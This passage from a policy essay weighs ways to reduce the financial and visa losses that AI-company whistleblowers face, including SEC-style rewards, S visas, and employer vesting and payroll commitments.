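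Governments could pay rewards. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. They accept that rewards attract false reports, but think these do little harm if officials can recognise them. A larger weakness in this field is that if no law was broken, there is no penalty to share. Rewards are also rare. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips and made awards to 47 people, so an employee who resigns cannot count on one. Beri and Baker also propose giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with criminal investigations. They mainly have in mind people outside the country who know about smuggled chips, but an engineer in California whose visa depended on her employer would benefit even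 more.

Employers could do the most to reduce these losses, since they control most of them. A company could let shares vest monthly from the first month, so that no employee would lose all of them by leaving before a set date. It could promise to keep vesting an employee's shares while it investigates her concern, and for some months after any dismissal that follows. It could keep a dismissed visa holder on the payroll while she looks for another sponsor, which would probably delay the start of her 60-day grace period. A company could do all this without agreeing with the employee. If it says it welcomes warnings but will not spend a few months' pay on the people who give them, it leaves them with a risk that it could easily bear itself.
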